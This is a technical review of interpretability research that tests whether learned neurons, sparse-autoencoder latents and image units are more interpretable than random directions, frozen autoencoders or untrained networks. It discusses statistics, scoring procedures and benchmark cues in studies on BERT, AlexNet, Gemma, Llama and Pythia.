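The neurons' rate was 2 percentage points lower than that of the random directions, with a 95 per cent interval from about −22 to +19, so the data do not exclude a moderate advantage for either side. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the sets as independent. The 25 neuron sets are spread over four corpora, and the researchers counted patterns per neuron across corpora, so several sets may well belong to the same neuron. Giving the four corpora equal weight changes the rates only slightly, to 78 and 79 per cent. A later section discusses how many directions a comparison needs.

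Annotators also judged only whether each set of top-scoring examples had any pattern, and they answered yes for most sets from both learned and random directions. A direction that detected one concept perfectly therefore could not have scored much higher than a random direction did.

For someone who wants to interpret a direction in BERT, the important result is that annotators found convincing patterns in 82 per cent of the random directions. This figure estimates *p*₀, the rate of such patterns where there is no concept to detect. Even if every direction that detects a concept yielded a pattern, finding one would multiply the odds that the direction detects a concept by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2. With 33 random directions, the 95 per cent interval for *p*₀ runs from about 66 to 91 per cent, and even at the lower end the factor is only 1.5. Finding some pattern is thus very weak evidence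 in this setting, whether or not neurons differ from random directions. A stricter criterion, such as one specific property in all ten sentences, might have a much lower *p*₀, but the study does not report one.

Neurons are a weak basis for concluding that learned directions in general are no better than random ones, because training a network does not necessarily give each neuron a meaning of its own. Templeton and colleagues examined random samples of 50 neurons and 50 sparse-autoencoder latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons significantly less interpretable. A typical neuron was active in several unrelated contexts. Latents may also be better than random directions, but this does not follow from combining that result with one in which neurons did about as well as random directions. The two comparisons used different models and different ways of judging, and the one between latents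 and neurons did not include random directions.

### Rotating the units of an image network

Computer-vision researchers had already reached a different answer about units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, took the earlier claim that units and random combinations of units are equally meaningful and tested it against labelled images. Their data set, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The procedure for a single unit has three steps:

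1. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image locations in the data set.
2. Mark the image regions where the activation exceeds this threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both marked and labelled with the concept by the area that is either. If this ratio, called intersection over union, is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector of the concept. A unit that passes for several concepts counts only for the best match.

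The researchers counted the different concepts that had at least one detector among the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, which replaces every unit with a random combination of all 256 and preserves the distances between activations. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 per cent fewer concepts. Partial rotations had a smaller effect, which grew with the amount of rotation.

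A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed this in practice in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They retrained the upper layers of a scene classifier on the original activations and then on rotated ones, and reached 51.9 and 51.7 per cent accuracy. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of detectors fell in both networks.

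If a unit's axis were no different from any other direction, a rotation would change which concepts have detectors but not how many. The result is therefore good evidence that training had given this layer's axes a special role. It is less clear that people would have seen the difference, because human raters saw image patches only for the original units, not for the rotated directions. Looking at 15 highly activating patches per unit, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people.

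The scoring gives no credit to a direction that responds to something outside Broden's vocabulary, however obvious the pattern is to a viewer. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of how well people can interpret recent vision models, makes this criticism and adds that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being interpretable. The 80 per cent refers to distinct concepts, so ten rotated directions that all detected the sky would count once. The share of directions that match some concept could therefore have fallen by less.

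An example from Zhou and colleagues partly reconciles the two sides. For each of several concepts, they compared the best single unit with the best direction in a rotated layer. For heads, the rotated direction's top-scoring patches looked highly consistent, but its intersection over union across the whole data set was lower than the unit's. Someone reading only the top examples would have accepted this direction as a head detector. Random directions may therefore have coherent top examples, as in the digit and BERT experiments, and still detect labelled concepts less well than units do.

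### Predicting activations from top examples

Asking annotators to predict how a unit will respond to a new image is a stricter test than asking them to report a pattern. Any property the examples share can count as a pattern, but a prediction can be wrong.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 predictions from crowd workers for 767 units in nine image models. Workers saw the nine images that activated a unit most strongly and the nine that activated it least, then chose which of two further images would activate it more. In the easiest version, these two images also came from the extremes of the ranking, and workers chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were natural images, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

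For two of the models, the researchers kept the same reference images but took the two test images from less extreme positions, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the less extreme images did not obviously belong to a separate mode of behaviour. People had learned how the unit behaved at the top of its range and much less about the rest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a similar decline for sparse-autoencoder latents. Only the group with the highest accuracy stayed predictable from the strongest activations to the weakest, while accuracy fell more steeply for the other groups.

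The 80 per cent accuracy is far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it does not show that units are better than random directions. The top images for a random direction also tend to resemble one another, so people could probably match a new top image to them more often than by guessing. The relevant baseline is people's accuracy on random directions, which the main experiment did not measure.

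An earlier experiment had a more informative control, a group that saw no examples. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants saw two copies of an image that strongly activated a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1. Each copy had a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels underneath, and participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Those who also saw nine of the unit's top-scoring images chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those who saw no examples.

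People with top examples beat guessing by 17 points, and people without them beat it by 10. General knowledge about images would explain those 10 points, since a rule that chose the version with the main object still visible was right 63 per cent of the time without using any information about the unit. The top examples therefore added 7 points, and a comparison with guessing alone would have more than doubled their apparent contribution. Artificial images optimized to activate the unit helped no more than natural ones.

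Human experiments on this scale are expensive, so Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the judgement in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. Their interpretability index is the average similarity among a direction's five top-scoring images, measured using the features of a trained image network. They validated the approach on the human responses from the 2023 experiment, which cover only neurons. In early layers of one model, the similarity measure separated people's correct choices from their wrong ones with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did worse in later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer.

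There they compared 256 neurons with directions found by K-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into groups and returns the centre of each group. The K-means directions scored higher than the neurons. This supports the view that neurons are a poor sample of learned directions, but the researchers did not test random directions. Part of the advantage may come from the method, because K-means groups images with similar activations and the index is higher for directions whose top images are similar. The researchers found the same gap in an untrained network, although the shared property was more often colour before training and type of object after it.

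Two further results come closer to a null comparison. When Klindt and colleagues added the activations of two neurons, the sum often had a lower index than the better neuron of the pair. This is weak evidence that arbitrary combinations are worse than neurons, because comparing the sum with the better of two neurons favours the neurons. If all three scores were independent draws from the same distribution, the sum would still score below the better neuron in two-thirds of cases. The researchers also moved in steps from one K-means centre to another and found that the index dropped strongly in between, which is better evidence that the centres are special. However, they ranked images by distance from each point rather than by projection score, so the result is more about locations in the space than about directions.

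### Where the studies agree and why they differ

In both text and images, the top-ranked examples are unusually coherent, and the patterns people infer from them often don't hold for lower-ranked examples or in another corpus. Results differ on whether a unit's own axis is better than a random direction. Annotators found no difference in BERT, while the rotation test on AlexNet showed a large one.

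Some of the disagreement is probably due to differences between the tests. The BERT annotators could name any pattern they saw in ten sentences, whereas the rotation test required a match with a listed concept over a whole data set. A random direction can easily pass the first test if it points towards some cluster, but it passes the second only if it selects most of a concept's instances and not too much else.

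The parity in BERT and the disparity in AlexNet could also both be real, because the networks differ. AlexNet applies a function to each unit that replaces negative values with zero. Because the function acts on each unit separately, it treats the axes differently from all other directions, and Klindt and colleagues argue that such functions are why individual neurons acquire meanings at all. BERT's final layer ends with a linear map and a normalization step, with no such cut-off, so there is less reason to expect its axes to stand out. Training choices may also have an effect. Zhou and colleagues found significantly fewer concept detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which rescales the activations at each layer, and conjectured that it lets the network rotate its axes during training.

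Recent work has largely moved on from the neurons that these experiments used. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* takes its directions from sparse autoencoders to avoid neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The parity that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about the directions that researchers now interpret most often. Researchers have mostly used language models as judges to test whether those directions do better than random ones, because an autoencoder can have far more latents than people could read.

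## Automated scoring of learned latents against random and frozen ones

In automated scoring, one language model describes what a latent's top examples have in common, and a second uses the description to predict where else the latent fires. A wrong description can fail this test, so a null baseline should measure how often a random direction also passes.

### From top examples to a score

Bills and colleagues introduced the procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and later studies applied it to autoencoder latents. It has five steps:

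1. Run a large body of text through the network and collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a short description, such as "names of sports teams".
3. Collect other passages, some that activate the latent and some that do not.
4. Give the description and these new passages to a second language model, the scorer, which predicts where the latent fires.
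5. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activations.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, defines the three most common kinds of score:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token.
- In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and says whether any token in it fits the description.
- In fuzzing, the passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens fit the description.

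The simulation score is the correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *p*, pooled over all tokens *t*:

*r* = Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)(*pₜ* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*aₜ* − *ā*)² · Σ(*pₜ* − *p̄*)²)

This score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones. Detection and fuzzing produce yes-or-no answers and are commonly scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of activating passages that get a yes and the share of non-activating passages that get a no. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

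Test sets usually contain far more activating passages than ordinary text does. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) illustrates why with an imaginary latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01 per cent of tokens. It might never fire in a random sample of text, which would then be useless for testing the description. A balanced test avoids this problem but makes broad descriptions look better than they are. Suppose a latent fires in 1 per cent of passages, and the scorer correctly classifies 90 per cent of the activating passages and 90 per cent of the others. Its balanced accuracy is 0.9, but in ordinary text only about one in twelve of the passages it flags would activate the latent.

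Random directions benefit from this leniency. If a direction's highest-scoring passages come mostly from sports reports, the description "sports" will separate them from randomly chosen web text, even if the direction scores most sports reports no higher than other text.

Learned directions scored higher than a baseline of random directions in two early studies, one by Bills and colleagues and the other by Cunningham and colleagues (*Sparse autoencoders find highly interpretable features in language models*, 2023).

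### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of an autoencoder's score depends on what it learns. They trained ordinary autoencoders alongside three kinds with one part held at or near random values:

- In a frozen decoder, every decoder vector keeps its random starting value. The encoder trains freely.
- In a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder vector can move, provided that its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder again trains freely.
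- In a frozen encoder, every encoder vector keeps its random starting value. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They reasoned that an autoencoder that learns meaningful features should clearly outperform all three. The activations came from layers 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of the 32 in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The autoencoders had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and each trained on 500 million tokens of web text.

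For the automated scores, the researchers drew 200 random latents from each autoencoder, leaving out those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, described each latent from up to 15 of its top-scoring sequences. In a detection test, a separate copy then used the description to judge which of 100 sequences activated the latent. Fifty of them did, at varying strengths, and the other 50 were random sequences that did not. The score is the share of correct answers.

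The clearest figures are for BatchTopK, a type of autoencoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. The fully trained version had a mean score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen version 0.88. Roughly 30 per cent of the frozen-encoder latents scored above 0.7. These scores come from a single run. The researchers also read the best-scoring latents, and some from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder versions had quite abstract descriptions, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

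They also ran two tests that need no descriptions. One, sparse probing, measures whether single latents track known concepts, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. For each concept, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a linear probe on that latent alone. Random guessing would score 0.5.

The editing test, RAVEL, measures whether editing latents changes one fact without changing others. Given "Paris is in France", the researchers replaced some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. After a successful edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

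The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma, including stricter versions of the soft-frozen decoder. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
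| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, cosine at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched start | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarize the comparison between frozen and trained autoencoders as 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The frozen scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 for probing is from the frozen decoder with a covariance-matched start, which scored only 0.55 on editing, and the 0.73 for editing is from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.66 on probing. No single frozen autoencoder came close to the trained one on all of these tests.

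### What training could still change

In two of these baselines, the frozen decoder and the soft-frozen decoder, the encoder trains freely. An automated interpretability score measures only how well a description predicts when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder. The top-scoring examples of these latents are therefore the top examples of learned directions, and a high score for them does not show that random directions score well.

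The soft-frozen decoder vectors are not random either. Take a feature with direction *f*, of length one, and a random starting vector *w*₀ perpendicular to it. Training can move the decoder vector to

*w* = 0.8*w*₀ + 0.6*f*

Because *w*₀ and *f* are perpendicular, *w* has squared length 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with the starting vector is 0.8, as the constraint requires, and its cosine with the feature is 0.6.

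In Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and the best of 73,728 random vectors reaches only about 0.09. A cosine of 0.6 is therefore far higher than chance would produce. Most starting vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so almost every latent has this much freedom to move towards one.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude instead that the soft-frozen decoder is unlikely to align with features beyond chance. Each soft-frozen vector can move only within a cap around its starting point, and they calculate that the probability of any cap containing a given feature direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This bound is relevant to exact matches, but a vector can point substantially towards a feature without matching it.

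They chose the 0.8 limit after watching an ordinary autoencoder train. After a tenth of its training, it explained 82 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end. At that point its decoder vectors still had cosines of around 0.8 with their starting values. The researchers take this as a sign that training makes only small adjustments to random vectors. But a vector with a cosine of 0.8 has turned by 37 degrees, and training determined the direction of the turn.

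The table supports the view that this limited freedom matters. A limit of 0.90 allows a cosine of up to 0.44 with a perpendicular feature, and a limit of 0.95 allows 0.31. The editing score, which depends on what the decoder adds back to the network's activations, falls slowly over this range, from 0.728 to 0.681, and then drops to 0.562 when the decoder is completely frozen. Freezing the decoder does not lower the probing score, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which depend on the encoder. The 0.90 and 0.95 versions have no error estimates, and the editing scores in the other rows have standard deviations of about 0.03 to 0.05, so the smaller differences may be noise.

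The soft-frozen result still shows that a high automated interpretability score alone does not establish that a latent's decoder vector matches a feature the network uses. In a separate test on artificial data, a feature counted as recovered only if some decoder vector had a cosine above 0.8 with it. A soft-frozen latent can fall well short of that threshold and still get a high automated score.

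### The frozen encoder as a random-direction baseline

The frozen encoder is much closer to the null that earlier sections describe. Each of its latents scores inputs on a random vector, and training sets only the cut-off above which the latent fires. On average, 160 of the 73,728 latents (about 0.2 per cent) are active on a token, so the activating sequences in the test contain tokens whose scores on a random direction are in the extreme upper tail.

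About 30 per cent of these latents scored above 0.7. Scores from guessing on 100 sequences have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so guessing would almost never score that high. A sizeable minority of random directions in Gemma therefore have top examples with a describable and predictive pattern, as expected under the cluster model.

Korznikov and colleagues do not state what share of trained latents scored above 0.7, but the latents' mean score of 0.90 implies that it was at least two-thirds. If a share *q* scored above 0.7, the mean could be at most 0.7 + 0.3*q*. A score above 0.7 is therefore between 2.2 and 3.3 times as common among trained latents as among random directions. In the BERT experiment, finding a pattern could multiply the odds by only about 1.2. A detection test with this threshold is therefore more informative than the annotators' question, though still modest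 evidence about any one latent. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, text and judges.

This also partly explains why the frozen baselines seem to contradict Bills and Cunningham. The nearly equal scores of 0.88 and 0.90 are for latents with trained encoders. Scores fall when the encoder is random, which is consistent with the earlier finding that learned directions score higher than random ones.

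Korznikov and colleagues also compared completely random autoencoders with trained ones on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They showed images from four points in each latent's activation range, not only the top. Some trained latents in two of the layers looked clearer than the random ones, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. They did not have raters count patterns, so this comparison has the same weakness as the early ones by Szegedy and colleagues.

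### The gaps in probing and editing

On the probing test, the frozen encoder had much of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. At layer 12 of Gemma, it scored 0.138 above chance, which is 62 per cent of the trained BatchTopK autoencoder's margin of 0.221. The share was 73 per cent at layer 19 and 80 per cent in Llama.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, and the test picks the best one. This is a good reason to give a null baseline as many latents as the autoencoder under study. Comparing a hand-picked learned latent with a single random direction would measure the effect of selection as well as training.

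The claim that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders is stronger than the statistics support. The researchers compared the two 30 times on each measure, once for each combination of five frozen variants, two architectures and three layers. In one-sided tests on three seeds, trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Three seeds give little statistical power, so the nonsignificant comparisons do not establish equality.

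Trained and frozen autoencoders probably score nearly the same on editing at two of the three layers because the edits have little effect. An edit that does nothing scores about 0 for changing the target fact and about 1 for leaving the others alone, for an average of about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained autoencoders scored 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama, the trained ones scored 0.53 and the frozen ones between 0.48 and 0.52.

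One of the Llama autoencoders had evidently failed. It explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.500, yet its editing score was 0.485, the same as a working frozen decoder with the same architecture. When even the trained autoencoder barely beats one that encodes nothing on this score, a tie between trained and frozen versions is little evidence about either.

Only layer 12 allows a real comparison. The trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.22 above 0.5 at that layer, the frozen encoder 0.14 above, and the fully frozen decoder 0.06 above or less. The frozen encoder's result is still impressive for random firing patterns, although its decoder was trained freely and the mask determined which latents to change.

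### Recovering known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to form each activation. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder vector exceeded 0.8.

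When all features were equally common, the two highlighted architectures, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, each explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 features. When some features were much more common than others, explained variance rose to 71 per cent, and the autoencoders recovered 297 and 225 features respectively (9 and 7 per cent of the total), almost all of them among the most common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well while finding few of the directions that generated it.

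The researchers describe the first version as the simplest setting, but its space is very crowded. Random unit vectors in 100 dimensions have cosines of about 0.1. With 20 features active, an inactive feature's true direction gets a score with a standard deviation of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, while an active feature typically scores about 1. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would outscore a typical active one, so even an encoder that used the true directions would make many mistakes. In a space with as many dimensions as Gemma's, 73,728 features and 160 active at once, the same calculation gives only about five such inactive features. Failure in the artificial test may therefore exaggerate the difficulty in a real network, if real features resemble random directions at all.

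However, a fourth architecture, TopK, recovered the true directions much better in the artificial setting. On SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with correlated features, the average best cosine similarity between true and learned directions was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK, with 100 active latents each. On Gemma, though, frozen versions of TopK remained competitive with the trained one.

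Korznikov and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions. In the abstract of the February 2026 preprint, they conclude that autoencoders in their current state do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. In the abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that autoencoders have learned meaningful features, and they offer the baselines as an evaluation protocol. Even in the preprint, they say the work is not a verdict on autoencoders as a paradigm.

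The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that some scores change little even when what an autoencoder can learn is heavily restricted. The experiments do not show that trained latents are no better than random directions, because the frozen encoder did worse than the trained version on nearly every measure. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, covered in the next section, randomizes the network instead of the autoencoder and raises a similar doubt about automated scores.

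### Noise in the scores

A gap of 0.02 between trained and soft-frozen latents is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies across repeated runs on the same autoencoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured this variation for SAEBench, a standard suite of autoencoder tests. The suite includes versions of the three tests used by Korznikov and colleagues. Chanin ran each test in the suite five times with different random seeds on one existing autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

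He used the standard deviation *s* of the five scores to compute the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95 per cent level, about 3.93*s*. This difference was 0.016 for automated interpretability, where *s* was 0.004, and 0.035 for probing with one latent.

By these thresholds, the 0.02 interpretability gap between soft-frozen and trained latents is barely detectable. The best frozen probing score was 0.029 below the trained one, which is within the noise, but the frozen encoder's was 0.083 below, which is not. The thresholds are only a guide when applied to another study's autoencoders, and they may be too low. Korznikov and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds for one-latent probing of the trained BatchTopK autoencoder, nearly three times Chanin's.

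A larger probing test could separate trained from frozen autoencoders much more precisely. SAEBench's original test uses five data sets, and a newer one uses 113. The smallest reliable difference on the newer one is 0.004 for one latent.

Chanin also checked whether better autoencoders get better scores, which is possible only where the true features are known. On artificial data, probing scores generally rose with the true quality of the autoencoder. Two other SAEBench scores, which measure how deleting latents affects a probe, tracked quality poorly. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained on Gemma, so an untrained autoencoder would appear better than a finished one. On one of these scores, an autoencoder given the exact true features came below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin could not test automated interpretability scores this way because they need real text.

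### Choices that change the scores

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the scoring procedure itself. For about 250 latents in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they changed one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the descriptions, or the wording of the descriptions. They also compared different kinds of autoencoder.

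For every score and both models, the four procedural choices together accounted for more of the variance in scores than the kind of autoencoder did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the sampling of examples alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance, compared with less than 7 per cent for the kind of autoencoder. Detection was the most stable score, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change.

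The choice of text affected the scores of individual latents much more than the average score. The mean detection score on Pythia varied only between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But when van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples from the same collection, stable differences between latents accounted for only 18 per cent of the variance in detection scores on Pythia and 7 per cent on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring latents in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

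Part of this could arise because the latents are about equally easy to describe, which leaves few stable differences to find. Either way, one high score is a poor reason to single out a latent. Comparing the average scores of learned and random directions is more reliable, provided that both go through the same procedure.

Most studies weight all latents equally, so the average score can be high even if the latents that contribute most to the total activation are poorly described. In the autoencoders that Zhang and Wang examined, which had thousands of latents, the ten that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were also systematically less interpretable. A random sample of 200 latents from a dictionary of 73,728 would probably include none of the top ten.

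### Scoring without reading the description

Chen asked whether a rule could pass these tests while ignoring the description. The first case came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes autoencoder latents with automated scores. Its stored fuzzing tests use 17-token windows cut around the latent's peak activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of activating examples. In the non-activating examples, the procedure marks tokens chosen with a fixed random seed and hardly ever marks the middle one.

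Chen's rule is to answer yes whenever the middle token is marked. On 1,001 stored runs for 500 latents in GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

The 0.979 score depends on Chen's reconstruction of which tokens were marked, because Neuronpedia stores the language models' answers but not the marks. Chen rebuilt the marks from the website's code and an inferred seed. If the marks in non-activating examples had random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A different rule, which uses only the number of marks, does not depend on the seed and scored 0.969.

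The files that OpenAI released for Bills and colleagues' simulation scores contain a similar cue, because they list each neuron's top-scoring sequences first. A rule that predicts activity on the first five sequences reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its correlation is somewhat inflated.

The language models may not have exploited these cues. The examples that test this are those in which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer. There were only 16 of them for each scorer, and the language models rarely followed the cue in them. Chen also found that Jev, a commercial model, gave higher simulation scores on stored snippets than on ordinary text for 44 of 49 latents, but a preregistered test did not show that the cue changed the latents' ranking.

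The audit mostly affects how to interpret a score reported on its own. A rule can score above 0.84 without any understanding of the text, although guessing would be expected to score only 0.5. Comparison with a random direction put through the same procedure can remove the contribution of the cues, since its test items contain the same ones. The mark cues also do not apply to the detection scores of Korznikov and colleagues, because a detection test has no marks.

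Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best rule based on position alone on the same items and drops sharply when the scorer receives a shuffled description. Chen tested this on windows cut at random points from ordinary text. Jev's simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best position rule scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

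However, shuffling descriptions only tests whether a description fits its direction. A random direction whose top examples share a topic could also have an accurate description, and its score would also fall sharply after shuffling. Testing whether training made a latent special therefore still requires a comparison with random directions. Intruder tasks, described in a later section, avoid written descriptions altogether.

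### Scores based on labelled concepts

Comparing latents with existing human labels, as Network Dissection did for image units, also avoids the explainer and scorer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) did this for autoencoders trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, and made an untrained autoencoder part of the score.

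For each labelled attribute, such as a striped belly in photographs of birds, the method first picks the latent whose firing best fits the labels. It then adds latents that cover images the earlier ones missed, until the match stops improving. It measures the match with the F1 score, which is high only if the chosen latents fire on most images with the attribute and few without it. A larger dictionary offers more candidates, so it gets better matches by chance. The method corrects for this by running the same search on an untrained autoencoder with random weights and subtracting that score from the trained autoencoder's.

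A latent can correlate with a label without responding to the attribute itself. For example, a latent that correlates with striped bellies might respond to trees, if most birds with striped bellies were photographed in trees. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues also made pairs of synthetic images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid belly changed to a striped one. They checked whether the latents matched to the new attribute switched on and those matched to the old one switched off.

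They report that, of the metrics they evaluated, only these two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The two metrics disagreed about larger dictionaries, which matched the labels better but tended to respond less appropriately to the changed images. A researcher who relied on matching alone might therefore choose an autoencoder that is too large. Like Network Dissection, the method depends on labels, which don't exist for many of the concepts that people hope to find in language models.

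## Untrained networks as the null baseline

A random direction in a trained network can have coherent top examples because the activations reflect what the network has learned. Randomizing the network's weights removes that explanation, so any pattern that remains must come from the data, the architecture or the analysis.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made this comparison well known. A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and checked whether the maps changed. They also retrained the classifier on shuffled labels. The maps changed a lot for some methods but barely changed for others. A method that multiplies each pixel by a gradient, for instance, can show an object's outline even if the gradient is random,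 because the outline is already in the pixels. A viewer could easily mistake that outline for evidence that the classifier relied on the object.

### Five versions of the same language model

Heap and colleagues applied the same check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took five models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared five versions of each. An embedding is the vector the network uses to represent a token before the first layer.

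| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Does a token always start with the same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned | Yes |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Yes |
| Fully re-randomized | Random, matched in the same way | Random, matched in the same way | Yes |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training | Yes |
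| Control | Fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence | Learned | No |

The researchers trained autoencoders on the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer adds its output to. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the vector has entries, and up to 32 latents could be active on a token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions for 100 random latents from each autoencoder, then took a fuzzing test in which it rated passages with marked tokens. The score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one.

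In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and its three randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Detection tests gave a similar result. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but they were still closer to the trained network than to the control. The gap between the randomized versions and the trained network narrowed as the models grew.

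The randomized networks also tended to score close to the trained one on measures of reconstruction quality, and the re-randomized networks were often closer than the step-0 network. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because re-randomizing preserved the overall size of the trained weights, which can change greatly during training. If so, different untrained networks can give different null baselines, and a researcher has to decide which properties of the trained weights to keep.

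The control is easy to beat because its latents respond to vectors that have no fixed relation to the words, so no description in terms of words could predict them well. But it does help rule out the explanation that the high scores came from the position of the marks in the fuzzing test, which Chen showed can sometimes reveal the answer. If such cues had produced the high scores, they should have raised the control's score too.

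### What a random network preserves

Random weights scramble a network's representation without necessarily destroying its structure. If an activation *a* is a sum of feature directions *wᵢ* with strengths *fᵢ*, most of them zero, multiplying it by any matrix *W* gives

*Wa* = *f*₁(*Ww*₁) + *f*₂(*Ww*₂) + …

Multiplying *a* by *W* changes the directions but not their strengths, so an autoencoder trained on *Wa* could find a sparse description similar to the one it would have found for *a*, as long as *W* keeps the directions distinguishable.

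Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a random two-layer network. The outputs still had sparse descriptions. Outputs for unstructured Gaussian inputs were almost as easy to describe sparsely, which suggests that random layers can create sparse structure as well as preserve it. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in the Pythia experiments.

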